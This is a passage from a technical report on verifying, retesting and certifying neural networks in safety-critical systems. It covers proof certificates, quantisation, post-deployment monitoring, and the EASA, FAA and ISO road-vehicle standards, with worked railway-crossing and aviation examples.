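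A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run it through the network. For a proof, the tool can issue a certificate that a much simpler program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that records every split into cases. Each branch ends with a list of numbers that proves no violation is possible there.

The small network needs no splits, so its tree has one branch. A violation would require y < 0.7. The checker doubles the bound x₂ ≥ 0.4 to get 2x₂ ≥ 0.8, then subtracts the inequality for y to get 2x₂ − y > 0.1. But the network's equations give 2x₂ − y = 0, so no violation exists. The certificate need only list the multipliers, such as the 2 for the bound on x₂, and the checker only multiplies, adds and compares.

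*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes checking proofs with exact fractions, so that neither rounding nor errors in the original solver can make a false proof pass. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check the certificate for one branch grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The main obstacle is the number of branches, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network as modelled, and the deployed system's arithmetic may differ from the model's.

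### Where proof is practical now

Proof is most useful for small networks whose inputs are measured quantities, such as controllers, collision-avoidance networks and predictors of wear. One example is a set of networks, contributed by Collins Aerospace, that predict the remaining life of parts. The properties to be proved include that the prediction stays within limits for given sensor ranges and that it moves in the expected direction as the readings change. Several tools proved or disproved the property in all 62 cases.

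For medium-sized image classifiers, proof is practical for small changes to selected images, especially changes that a single number can describe. At the level crossing, engineers could take one photograph and vary only its brightness, by a factor from 0.95 to 1.05. As the factor varies, the outputs of a ReLU network follow connected straight segments, which a tool can trace from end to end. This is usually far easier than covering every pattern of noise in 30,000 pixel values.

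Full-size object detectors, large transformers and weather effects that no trustworthy formula describes still need statistical tests. Formal tools can help in these cases by finding counterexamples, which are valid even if the tool is not sound.

Suppliers should report inconclusive cases separately. Suppose a tool tries to prove the brightness property for 1,000 images and returns 930 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 50 timeouts. The property holds for between 93% and 98% of these images. Leaving out the timeouts would give 97.9%, but the tool proved the property for only 93% of the images, and an assessor should compare that figure with the threshold.

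## Retesting on the final hardware and in operation

A proof or test result applies to the network the engineers examined, which usually ran on a large development computer. The installed network may run on a small processor in a trackside cabinet, with different software and less precise numbers. The camera, the road and the traffic can also change over the years. Engineers therefore need to check the thresholds again after installation and at intervals while the network is in service.

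### How installation changes the calculations

Developers often shrink a network by quantisation, which means storing its weights less precisely. Training usually produces 32-bit weights, while small devices often use 8 or 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these run from −1 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125, the two-input neuron's weight of 0.8 becomes 0.75, while its weight of −0.5 stays the same.

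For inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, quantisation lowers the neuron's output from 0.6 to 0.55. This is still above the cut-off of 0.5, so the label remains "occupied" and a test on this input would show no change. But the original neuron kept its label when each input changed by up to 0.077, while the quantised one keeps it only for changes of up to 0.04 (0.05/1.25).

The order of a calculation can also change, because processors split long sums differently and round at different points. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on one processor with two sets of arithmetic routines. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the outputs differed slightly for all 1,000 images, but no label changed. An 8-bit version gave identical outputs with both sets of routines and on four devices.

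Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order if no intermediate total is too large for the hardware. Some PC processors cap intermediate totals at 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, but these processors would return 32,767.

Small differences matter more when a program has to choose between close candidates. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Running its main part at 16 bits instead of 32 changed the top-ranked prediction in 15.7% to 25.0% of cases, depending on the hardware. At 32 bits, the top-ranked prediction differed between pairs of chips in only 0.3% to 2.0% of cases. A different prediction is not necessarily worse, but test results for one version would not apply to the other.

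The software can also contain errors. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports 13 faulty operations on a Huawei platform, though many seem to be used for training and would matter less in an installed network. On AMD hardware, one operation gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs with the same input. *Quant-Trim in Practice* (2025) reports that quantised networks are sensitive to how each chip's software scales and clips numbers.

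A system's settings may not show which routines it ran. In one test, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a faster set of routines, and the software accepted the request without an error but then ran its default routines. An assessor should therefore ask for a log of the routines that ran.

### Retesting at deployment

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests to check that a change of arithmetic or software does not violate the thresholds. Where applicable, the assessment must cover the change of arithmetic in each operation and any reordering of the calculations. The tests are only recommended, so a railway that wants them should write them into the purchase contract.

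The simplest check is to run the original test data through the installed network and recalculate every result, including those for perturbed inputs. Adversarial searches also need to be repeated on the installed network because, as Szász and colleagues point out, a search on any other version can miss the installed network's failures.

Tests on recorded images bypass the installed camera. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites evidence that differences in how devices process camera images can noticeably change a network's predictions. Some of the test images should therefore come from the installed camera, with its final settings.

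### Measured effects of quantisation

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) compared image classifiers before and after quantisation. The table gives the share of images that one classifier, DeiT-s, labelled correctly. The last column averages that share over four severe changes to the images (altered contrast and three kinds of noise).

| Weights | Ordinary images | Severely altered images |
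|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4-bit | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3-bit | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2-bit | 4.6% | 0.2% |

At 4 bits, the network lost 0.9 percentage points on ordinary images but 5.6 points on those with altered contrast. A supplier that allowed a loss of 1 point and tested only ordinary images would have accepted the network. These are the worst cases the researchers found, so other changes may do less damage. Another network, ResNet50, lost only 0.15 points under one kind of noise, but its file shrank by just 7%. The software had evidently left most of the weights unquantised, so this is weak evidence that ResNet50 tolerates quantisation.

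Compression does not always reduce robustness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested 45 compressed versions of three classifiers on altered images, and 31 made no more errors than the originals. Many of the methods included further training, which may explain part of the improvement. For the version with the best result on altered images, errors on ordinary images had also fallen, from 12% to about 7%.

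The worst version made twice as many errors on altered images as the original. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 88% to 63%, so a routine test would have exposed the problem. The 4-bit DeiT-s is more worrying because its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

### Field trials, later review and benchmarks

ISO defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. These situations include both how the system is used and its surroundings. The bibliography of *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022* (2022), the Russian edition of Part 1, lists trials of eye-disease screening in clinics, automatic border gates at Stansted Airport and a robot in a railway station.

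A trial at the level crossing could show that maintenance staff knock the camera out of position when they clean it, a problem that stored images would not reveal. But a trial is a poor way to measure rare errors. In three months, one crossing has about 18 requests while someone is on the track. Even if the network detects all 18, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 15%.

In testing after the event, people judge the network's outputs once it has produced them. This suits tasks such as translation, which have too many acceptable answers to list in advance. It also lets the railway investigate a near miss using the recorded images. Reviewers should first judge each image without seeing the network's answer, because a confident "clear" may discourage them from looking for a person in the fog.

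Benchmarking compares several systems under the same conditions. An outside organisation can run the tests on data that no supplier has seen, so suppliers cannot tune their networks to the test. A buyer still needs separate results for the conditions at its own site.

### Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests

A recorded video stays the same whatever the network does. If the network brakes a car two seconds earlier than the original driver did, the recording cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time. A simulator calculates the next view from the network's last action, so it can test reachability. The simulator requires the model of the surroundings that ISO/IEC call for in Part 2.

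Simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations. They can check the simulation by recreating events from a field trial and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the final computer to a simulator, which sends it sensor signals in real time and responds to its commands. This exposes delays, lost images and faulty connections. If a network takes 0.05 seconds per image on the development computer but 0.25 seconds on a hot processor in the car, a car moving at 110 km/h travels another 6 metres before it reacts, even if every label is correct. If the simulator feeds images directly into the computer, the test leaves out the lens and the camera chip.

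### Checking samples of real use

Once a network is in operation, ISO/IEC require the organisation to collect representative data regularly and check them against the original thresholds. How often depends on the risk assessment, and high-risk uses need more frequent checks.

At a crossing where the network acts alone and receives 73 occupied requests a year, a fault that raises its miss rate from 2% to 10% causes almost six additional wrong releases a year. If staff check once a year and the next check always finds the fault, it lasts six months on average and causes about three additional wrong releases. Monthly checks would reduce this to about one for every four such faults.

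One crossing provides too few cases for that. It has about six occupied requests a month, and a network that misses 10% of them has a 53% chance of detecting all six. The railway could combine data from many similar crossings and add staged tests.

Selecting the images is also difficult because only about two in 1,000 randomly chosen requests come when the crossing is occupied. A radar could help staff find more of these cases, but they should also review some images in which neither the radar nor the network detected anyone.

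Staff can monitor changes in the inputs, known as drift, without labelling images. Windmann and colleagues recommend comparing data from different periods, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last year's night images were below a certain brightness and only 10% are now, the statistic is at least 0.2. A new street lamp might cause this change without making the network less accurate. Conversely, electric scooters could become common at the crossing while hardly affecting the brightness, so drift checks cannot replace labelled samples.

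### When the overall score hides a failure

The draft also requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold. As an example with invented figures, suppose a railway with about 137 crossings collects 10,000 images of occupied crossings in a year. After the acceptance test, the camera supplier installs an update that sharpens the images. Both test sets have the same mix of conditions.

| Condition | Images | Highest permitted miss rate | Misses at acceptance | Misses a year later |
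|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, by day | 6,000 | 3% | 90 (1.5%) | 60 (1.0%) |
| Rain, by day | 2,000 | 5% | 60 (3.0%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Night, without fog | 1,500 | 6% | 60 (4.0%) | 60 (4.0%) |
| Fog | 500 | 8% | 25 (5.0%) | 65 (13.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 4% | 235 (2.35%) | 235 (2.35%) |

The network labels 97.65% of the images correctly both times because the 40 additional misses in fog exactly offset the improvements by day. The result in fog is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the one-sided 95% lower bound on the miss rate is about 10.5%. The network no longer meets its threshold for fog, so the railway should withdraw automatic release in fog until engineers have corrected the fault.

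A random sample of 200 images would include only about 10 with fog, and the network would have a 25% chance of detecting the people in all 10. Staff should therefore select additional images with fog.

### Testing OOD detectors

If the network hands over control in unfamiliar conditions, its safety also depends on a detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A simple detector checks whether sensor readings lie within set ranges. Others measure how far an input is from the training data or how uncertain the network is. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to label i. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 98% and 2% give 0.10. Because confident predictions have low entropy even when they are wrong, a detector based on entropy misses confident mistakes.

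Monte Carlo dropout, which ISO/IEC also describe, runs the network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. Ten runs take roughly ten times as much computation as one, which may make the method too slow for a moving car.

Testers need two sets of inputs for the detector. One contains normal inputs, including difficult ones such as rain and low sun, and shows how often the detector raises a false alarm. The other contains several kinds of OOD input that the developers did not use to design the detector. Testers should report each kind separately, because a detector that recognises a covered lens may still miss an unfamiliar vehicle. As with the fog detector, they need to count joint failures.

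The cut-off involves a compromise. Suppose each crossing has 36,500 requests a year and 1 in 1,000 involves an OOD input.

| Cut-off | OOD inputs detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms per crossing a year | OOD inputs missed per crossing a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 365 | 2 |
| Less sensitive | 70% | 0.1% | 36 | 11 |

With the sensitive cut-off, a signaller responsible for 20 crossings gets about 20 false alarms a day, roughly ten for every genuine alarm. Each false alarm delays a train, and the signaller may start to dismiss alarms without looking. The other cut-off raises only two false alarms a day but misses six times as many OOD inputs. The railway has to weigh the harm from missed inputs against the delays and the effect on the signaller's attention.

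A detector's area under the curve, a common score that averages performance over all cut-offs, is little help with this choice because it includes cut-offs that would stop half of all trains. Testers should instead compare detectors at a false-alarm rate the railway can accept.

The detector also needs a test on the final hardware. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that small numerical differences carry over to anything that uses a network's continuous outputs. An entropy score could therefore cross the detector's cut-off even if the network's label stays the same.

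### Networks that keep learning

Some networks continue to adjust their weights in service. ISO/IEC require tests of the updated network on both the new and the earlier data, and a record of the results. Like any retraining, learning in service can worsen the network's answers to inputs unlike the new data. After a snowy winter, the crossing network might miss fewer people in snow (4% instead of 10%) but more in fog (9% instead of 5%). A test on the winter's images alone would show only the improvement.

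The old test images must stay out of the learning process. Testers should also compare each update with the original thresholds rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, twelve updates that each lose half a percentage point could all pass, for a total loss of 6 points.

The draft bases the frequency of these tests on risk and does not explicitly require a test before each update takes effect. If a network that controls trains learns every night but is tested monthly, about 30 untested versions could be used between tests. It would be safer to let a copy learn and install it only after it passes the tests. European aviation guidance excludes learning in service, while some medical regulators accept updates agreed in advance.

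### When to repeat the full assessment

For a full re-evaluation, such as one halfway through a system's life, ISO/IEC require the organisation to repeat the original verification and validation as well as the assessments made in operation. The organisation must also document how the network and its domain have changed. The draft does not list the events that should trigger a re-evaluation, so the organisation has to write its own list. The table gives a suggested list for the crossing.

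| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New software library or processor, same weights | Repeat all tests on the new installation, and proofs if the arithmetic has changed |
| New camera or image settings | Collect new images and repeat the tests for every condition |
| Retrained or updated network | Repeat the full assessment, including the old test data |
| A condition fails its threshold in service | Restrict use in that condition, find the cause, then reassess |
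| New kinds of road user or a new road layout | Revise the domain and hazard analysis, then repeat the full assessment |
| An accident or serious near miss | Preserve the data, investigate, and reassess every affected part |

Hardware is likely to change over a long service life. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* notes that embedded devices can stay in use for more than five years, so a railway may end up running the same network with several generations of processors and cameras. Tests on the newest hardware do not cover the older versions. When a network leaves service, ISO/IEC recommend a final assessment, which can help the designers of its replacement.

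## How the steps are applied to aircraft

Aircraft equipment needs approval before it enters service, mainly from EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. For software, both accept evidence prepared under the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers who follow it trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

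A neural network has no such code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in a workable route to approval, but both authorities have endorsed an earlier industry report that found the same gap.

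### Assurance levels

Aviation's integrity levels are called development assurance levels (DALs) and run from A to E. Engineers set a function's level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The probabilities below are the ones authorities use for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this with 95% confidence |
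|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous: a few people seriously injured or killed | 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | No calculation required | – |
| E | No effect on safety | None | – |

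The probabilities apply to the failure of a whole function, including its hardware. Developers of conventional level A software meet the strictest set of objectives in DO-178C rather than testing the software for 3 billion hours, and the authority accepts this as protection against programming errors. A software level therefore describes how carefully a team worked, not a measured failure rate. Much of that work consists of tracing requirements to code, which does not carry over to a trained network.

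### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The two bodies' 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft.

The draft keeps the existing standards for systems, software and hardware, and adds a layer between them for the "machine learning constituent". A constituent is one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, and the developer assesses it as a single unit. For a network that detects runways, the constituent would include the program that crops and scales the camera image. A scaling error can ruin the output even if the network and the program each pass their own tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that engineers must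 put the parts together before they can check whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one.

The objectives a developer must meet, and the documents needed to prove it, depend on how the system affects safety. The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and the network must stop learning before approval. The standard applies to aircraft functions only up to level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives level A or B. It does not cover human factors or information security.

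The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases, due in the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of June 2027. Even if the committee meets both dates, the first users will work for six months without the report's worked examples.

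### EASA's learning assurance

EASA set out what it expects from applicants before the standard was ready, in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). It calls these expectations "learning assurance". The aim is to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough, generalises to new data and is robust.

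The work follows a W-shaped process, with two descents into detail and two climbs back to verification:

1. Engineers write requirements for the constituent, define its domain, prepare the data and train the model.
2. They verify the trained model on independent data.
3. They convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and software.
4. They verify the installed version, then check the constituent and the whole system against their requirements.

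Checking the network after training, before it is converted and installed, helps engineers locate faults. If it misses 2% of runways at that point and 5% on the same images after installation, the conversion caused the increase. Engineers who had only the final figure might spend months collecting more training data instead of fixing the conversion.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the conditions in which the whole system must work, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes them in more detail for the constituent. For a landing camera, the first might specify daylight and a minimum visibility, while the second adds image contrast and blur from vibration. Developers must trace each ODD attribute to the corresponding attribute of the operational domain, where one exists. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD can be wider than the operational range.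 For example, if aircraft approach at angles of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, training on 2 to 4 degrees keeps the operational limits away from the edge of the data.

The paper does not prescribe a method for defining an operational design domain (ODD). In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure and a table format, which they applied to neural networks for collision avoidance. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. The extra detail helps only if it concerns attributes that affect the network, and an assessor would have to test whether they do. Werner and colleagues also warn that the car industry uses the term for the conditions of the whole system, so two suppliers may use it to mean different things.

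EASA expects written requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and protection against corruption, and for the independence of the training and test sets. The data must also be complete and representative with respect to the ODD. Stefani and colleagues showed, using simulated encounters, that developers have to check completeness and representativeness separately.

### Bounds on generalisation

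EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data. For a finished network tested on n independent, representative samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20/(2n)).

With 10,000 samples, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

A limit calculated from the training data needs a much wider margin, because training selects one network from a vast number of candidates, some of which would fit the data by chance. With M candidates, ln 20 becomes ln(20M). A network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so even a million training samples leave a margin of about 17 points. With a million weights, the margin exceeds 100 points and the limit is useless. Researchers have found tighter limits, but a separate test set is usually more practical evidence.

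EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find methods that could satisfy such objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis worked for two years on representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. According to EASA (2024), they assessed methods and tools on complex aviation use cases and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. For robustness, the consortium chose methods to suit the property being checked. For example, it considered formal methods necessary for reachability.

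EASA used MLEAP's first findings in Issue 2, but wrote there that methods for some of the hardest objectives were not yet available at the highest levels of criticality.

### What EASA has adopted

Issue 2 is guidance, and EASA can apply it to an individual project through special conditions agreed with the applicant. Binding rules are still in preparation, and EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and addresses the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA says it should also provide a framework for other areas of aviation later.

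The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Because Issue 3 is a consultation draft, it does not give suppliers an approved basis for such systems.

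### The FAA's position

The FAA starts from individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under its 2024 roadmap the FAA will use existing rules wherever they work and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the first approvals will cover only learned AI. Where the existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is needed in a document called an issue paper.

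The FAA has taken part in the work on ED-324, but it is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished network. It has described six characteristics on which it expects evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended domain
- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
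- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

The objection is reasonable, because a team can follow every procedure and still produce a network that fails in haze. Testing the finished network, as described in the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, would address it directly. But tests cannot replace records of the process. If near-duplicates of the training images got into the test set, the network's score would be misleadingly high, and only the records of how the team split the data would reveal the mistake.

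EASA is mainly concerned about timing, because it wants to use ED-324 to support its own rules. That concern seems well founded, since ED-324 missed its publication date.

### One application: recommending a cruise level

Collins Aerospace has taken a small neural network through the FAA's issue-paper process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D.

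Collins first gave the FAA a paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. They then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The agreement is a large step towards certifying neural networks under existing processes, but it does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and see the project as proof that authorities can certify neural networks this way.

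They do not give the project's thresholds or test results, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the network takes four inputs: the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the distance left to fly. The property is

|network's altitude − algorithm's altitude| ≤ 500 feet for every input in the domain.

Engineers divide each of the four inputs into ten bands, which gives 10,000 combinations. An aircraft close to its destination has burned most of its fuel, so the highest weights do not occur with the shortest distances. EASA's guidance therefore lets the range of one input depend on another. If 30% of the weight and distance combinations are impossible, 7,000 of the 10,000 combinations remain, and a complete dataset has examples of each. To make the test representative as well, engineers draw inputs in the proportions found in airline flight records.

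Labelling is easy because the old algorithm supplies the reference answer for any input. Engineers can therefore test 299,572 independent samples, the number needed to show that the failure rate is below 0.00001 if none fails. If the old algorithm takes two seconds per input, 100 processors can label all the samples in under two hours.

They can also go beyond sampling with Collins's region-by-region check of the error. With the other inputs fixed, the error anywhere in a band of weights is at most

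error at the centre + (steepest slope of the network + steepest slope of the algorithm) × half the band's width.

Suppose the error at the centre is 200 feet, the slopes are at most 300 and 250 feet per tonne, and the band is 1 tonne wide. The error is then at most 200 + (300 + 250) × 0.5 = 475 feet, which proves the property for that band. When all four inputs vary, each adds a term to this limit, so the bands have to be narrower. Cruising altitudes come in fixed steps, and a step has no maximum slope, so engineers would have to compare the two altitudes before rounding. Finally, they repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer.

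Little of this applies to a camera that guides a landing, which EASA and the company Daedalean used as a case study. People or other instruments must provide the labels, and showing the same failure rate would take about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. The Collins project is therefore a useful precedent for small networks with measured inputs, but a weak one for vision.

### Whether the level C ceiling is justified

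EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes levels A and B. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience and that some methods for the most critical functions do not exist yet. For air traffic equipment on the ground, which has its own scales, the guidance is one grade stricter than the draft ED-324. A supplier of this equipment could therefore follow ED-324 and still build a system that EASA will not accept.

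A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 300,000 hours annually. If no failure occurs, one year is enough to support the level C figure, but the level B figure would take a century and the level A figure 10,000 years. For conventional software, authorities accept traceable development instead of measurement. A large vision network lacks both the traceability for that approach and the test hours for measurement.

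Operating experience at lower levels will not close the gap by itself. Ten years of faultless level C operation by this fleet would support a claim of about one failure per million hours, still ten times the level B rate. But the experience could show whether learning assurance finds the errors it should, which would be evidence about the method as well as the product.

A drawback of the ceiling is that it gives developers a reason to build networks that only advise the pilot, even where the pilot has just seconds to judge the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that AI will help crews detect unexpected obstacles and recalculate safe flight paths. Many such functions can stay at level C or below if they are advisory, whereas a network that steers the aircraft by itself near the ground would probably be at level A or B. EASA (2026) warned, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities,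 that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. An advisory function should get a lower level only if tests show that pilots catch the network's errors in time.

Another way to use a network in a critical function is to back it up with conventional software. Existing practice sometimes allows a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failures. EASA currently rules out such reductions for items within a machine learning constituent. This seems sensible for a camera network whose monitor uses the same camera, since fog could make both fail, but less sensible when the backup can check every answer.

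In collision avoidance, the original table of advice can serve as the reference for the networks that compress it. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. One way to do this would be to compare the network with every entry in the table and store a correction wherever they differ. If the table had 10 million entries and the network got 1% of them wrong, the aircraft would carry 100,000 corrections, and its advice would match the original at every entry.

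This design and a network that looks for runways in haze are both limited to level C, although the evidence available for them is very different. That limit is justified for vision networks, and even level C will be hard to support where test data are sparse. The limit should be more flexible for small networks that engineers can check or prove across their whole domain. It would be better to let an applicant argue for level B when the proof covers every input in the domain, the installed arithmetic and the behaviour outside the domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind ED-324 has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

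## How the steps are applied to road vehicles and medical devices

ISO sets no limit on how critical a neural network's function in a car can be, whereas aviation sets the limit at level C. ISO's guidance on AI in road vehicles applies to any safety-related function, including emergency braking for pedestrians. Medical regulators also accept neural networks in devices whose errors could harm a patient. Both industries therefore depend heavily on the quality of the evidence for each product.

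### How three standards divide the work

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to parts of the vehicle that use AI. It refers readers to Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 for more guidance.

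In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain what each standard covers. A trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional program that crops its input images stays under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on sensing the surroundings, so a network that estimates a battery's charge needs only the other two standards. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, such as a sticker that hides a car from a camera. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend analysing attacks and accidents together, because the same weakness in a network can lead to both.

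ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

### Automotive integrity levels

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means drivers can hardly prevent harm). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table.

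| S + E + C | Level | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | An airbag inflates without a crash |
| 9 | ASIL C | Some kinds of unintended braking |
| 8 | ASIL B | The brake lights fail |
| 7 | ASIL A | Both rear lights fail |
| 6 or less | QM | Ordinary quality management is enough |

A network rated QM can still be hazardous. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A network might mistake a parallel road for the motorway and offer hands-free driving there. They rate this event S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so it is QM. But ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation.

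### Deriving requirements for the AI

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the other standards. It applies once engineers have assigned a safety requirement to the AI system, which they then refine until they can test it. In the motorway example, the original requirement is that the car use several different kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on a permitted road. Abbaspour and colleagues derive more specific requirements from it, including these:

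| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, noisy images, or light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
| Hazard analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 0.1 seconds, alerts the driver and slows down |
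| Known weaknesses | Every ten minutes, the system checks its sensors and recalibrates or switches sensors if GPS drift exceeds 10 metres |

The example shows how to turn a general aim into measurable limits, but some of the limits are inconsistent. At the example's minimum rate of five outputs a second, the network makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other reliability limit allows one. The self-check also tolerates GPS errors of up to 10 metres, but the robustness test covers only errors of up to 5 metres. An assessor should look for such gaps wherever one requirement relies on another.

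Together, the limits must also keep the risk for the whole car acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, at most one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. They give no evidence for this ratio, though they present the example only as a proof of concept. Showing directly that the car meets the target would take about 3 million kilometres of driving without an undesired event.

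*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its parts. According to the paper, the existing standards do not achieve this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

### Data and tests under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, covering requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Engineers use a safety analysis to find gaps in the data that could cause harm. They also link each AI safety requirement to its data requirements in both directions, so an assessor can trace a requirement such as "moderate fog" to the matching images, or trace a folder of images back to the reason the team collected them.

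Maintenance matters because carmakers keep adding data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which engineers collect errors from cars in use, correct the labels, retrain the network and install the new version. Each cycle moves difficult images into the training data, so the test set needs new ones. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the modified system also needs new approval before release.

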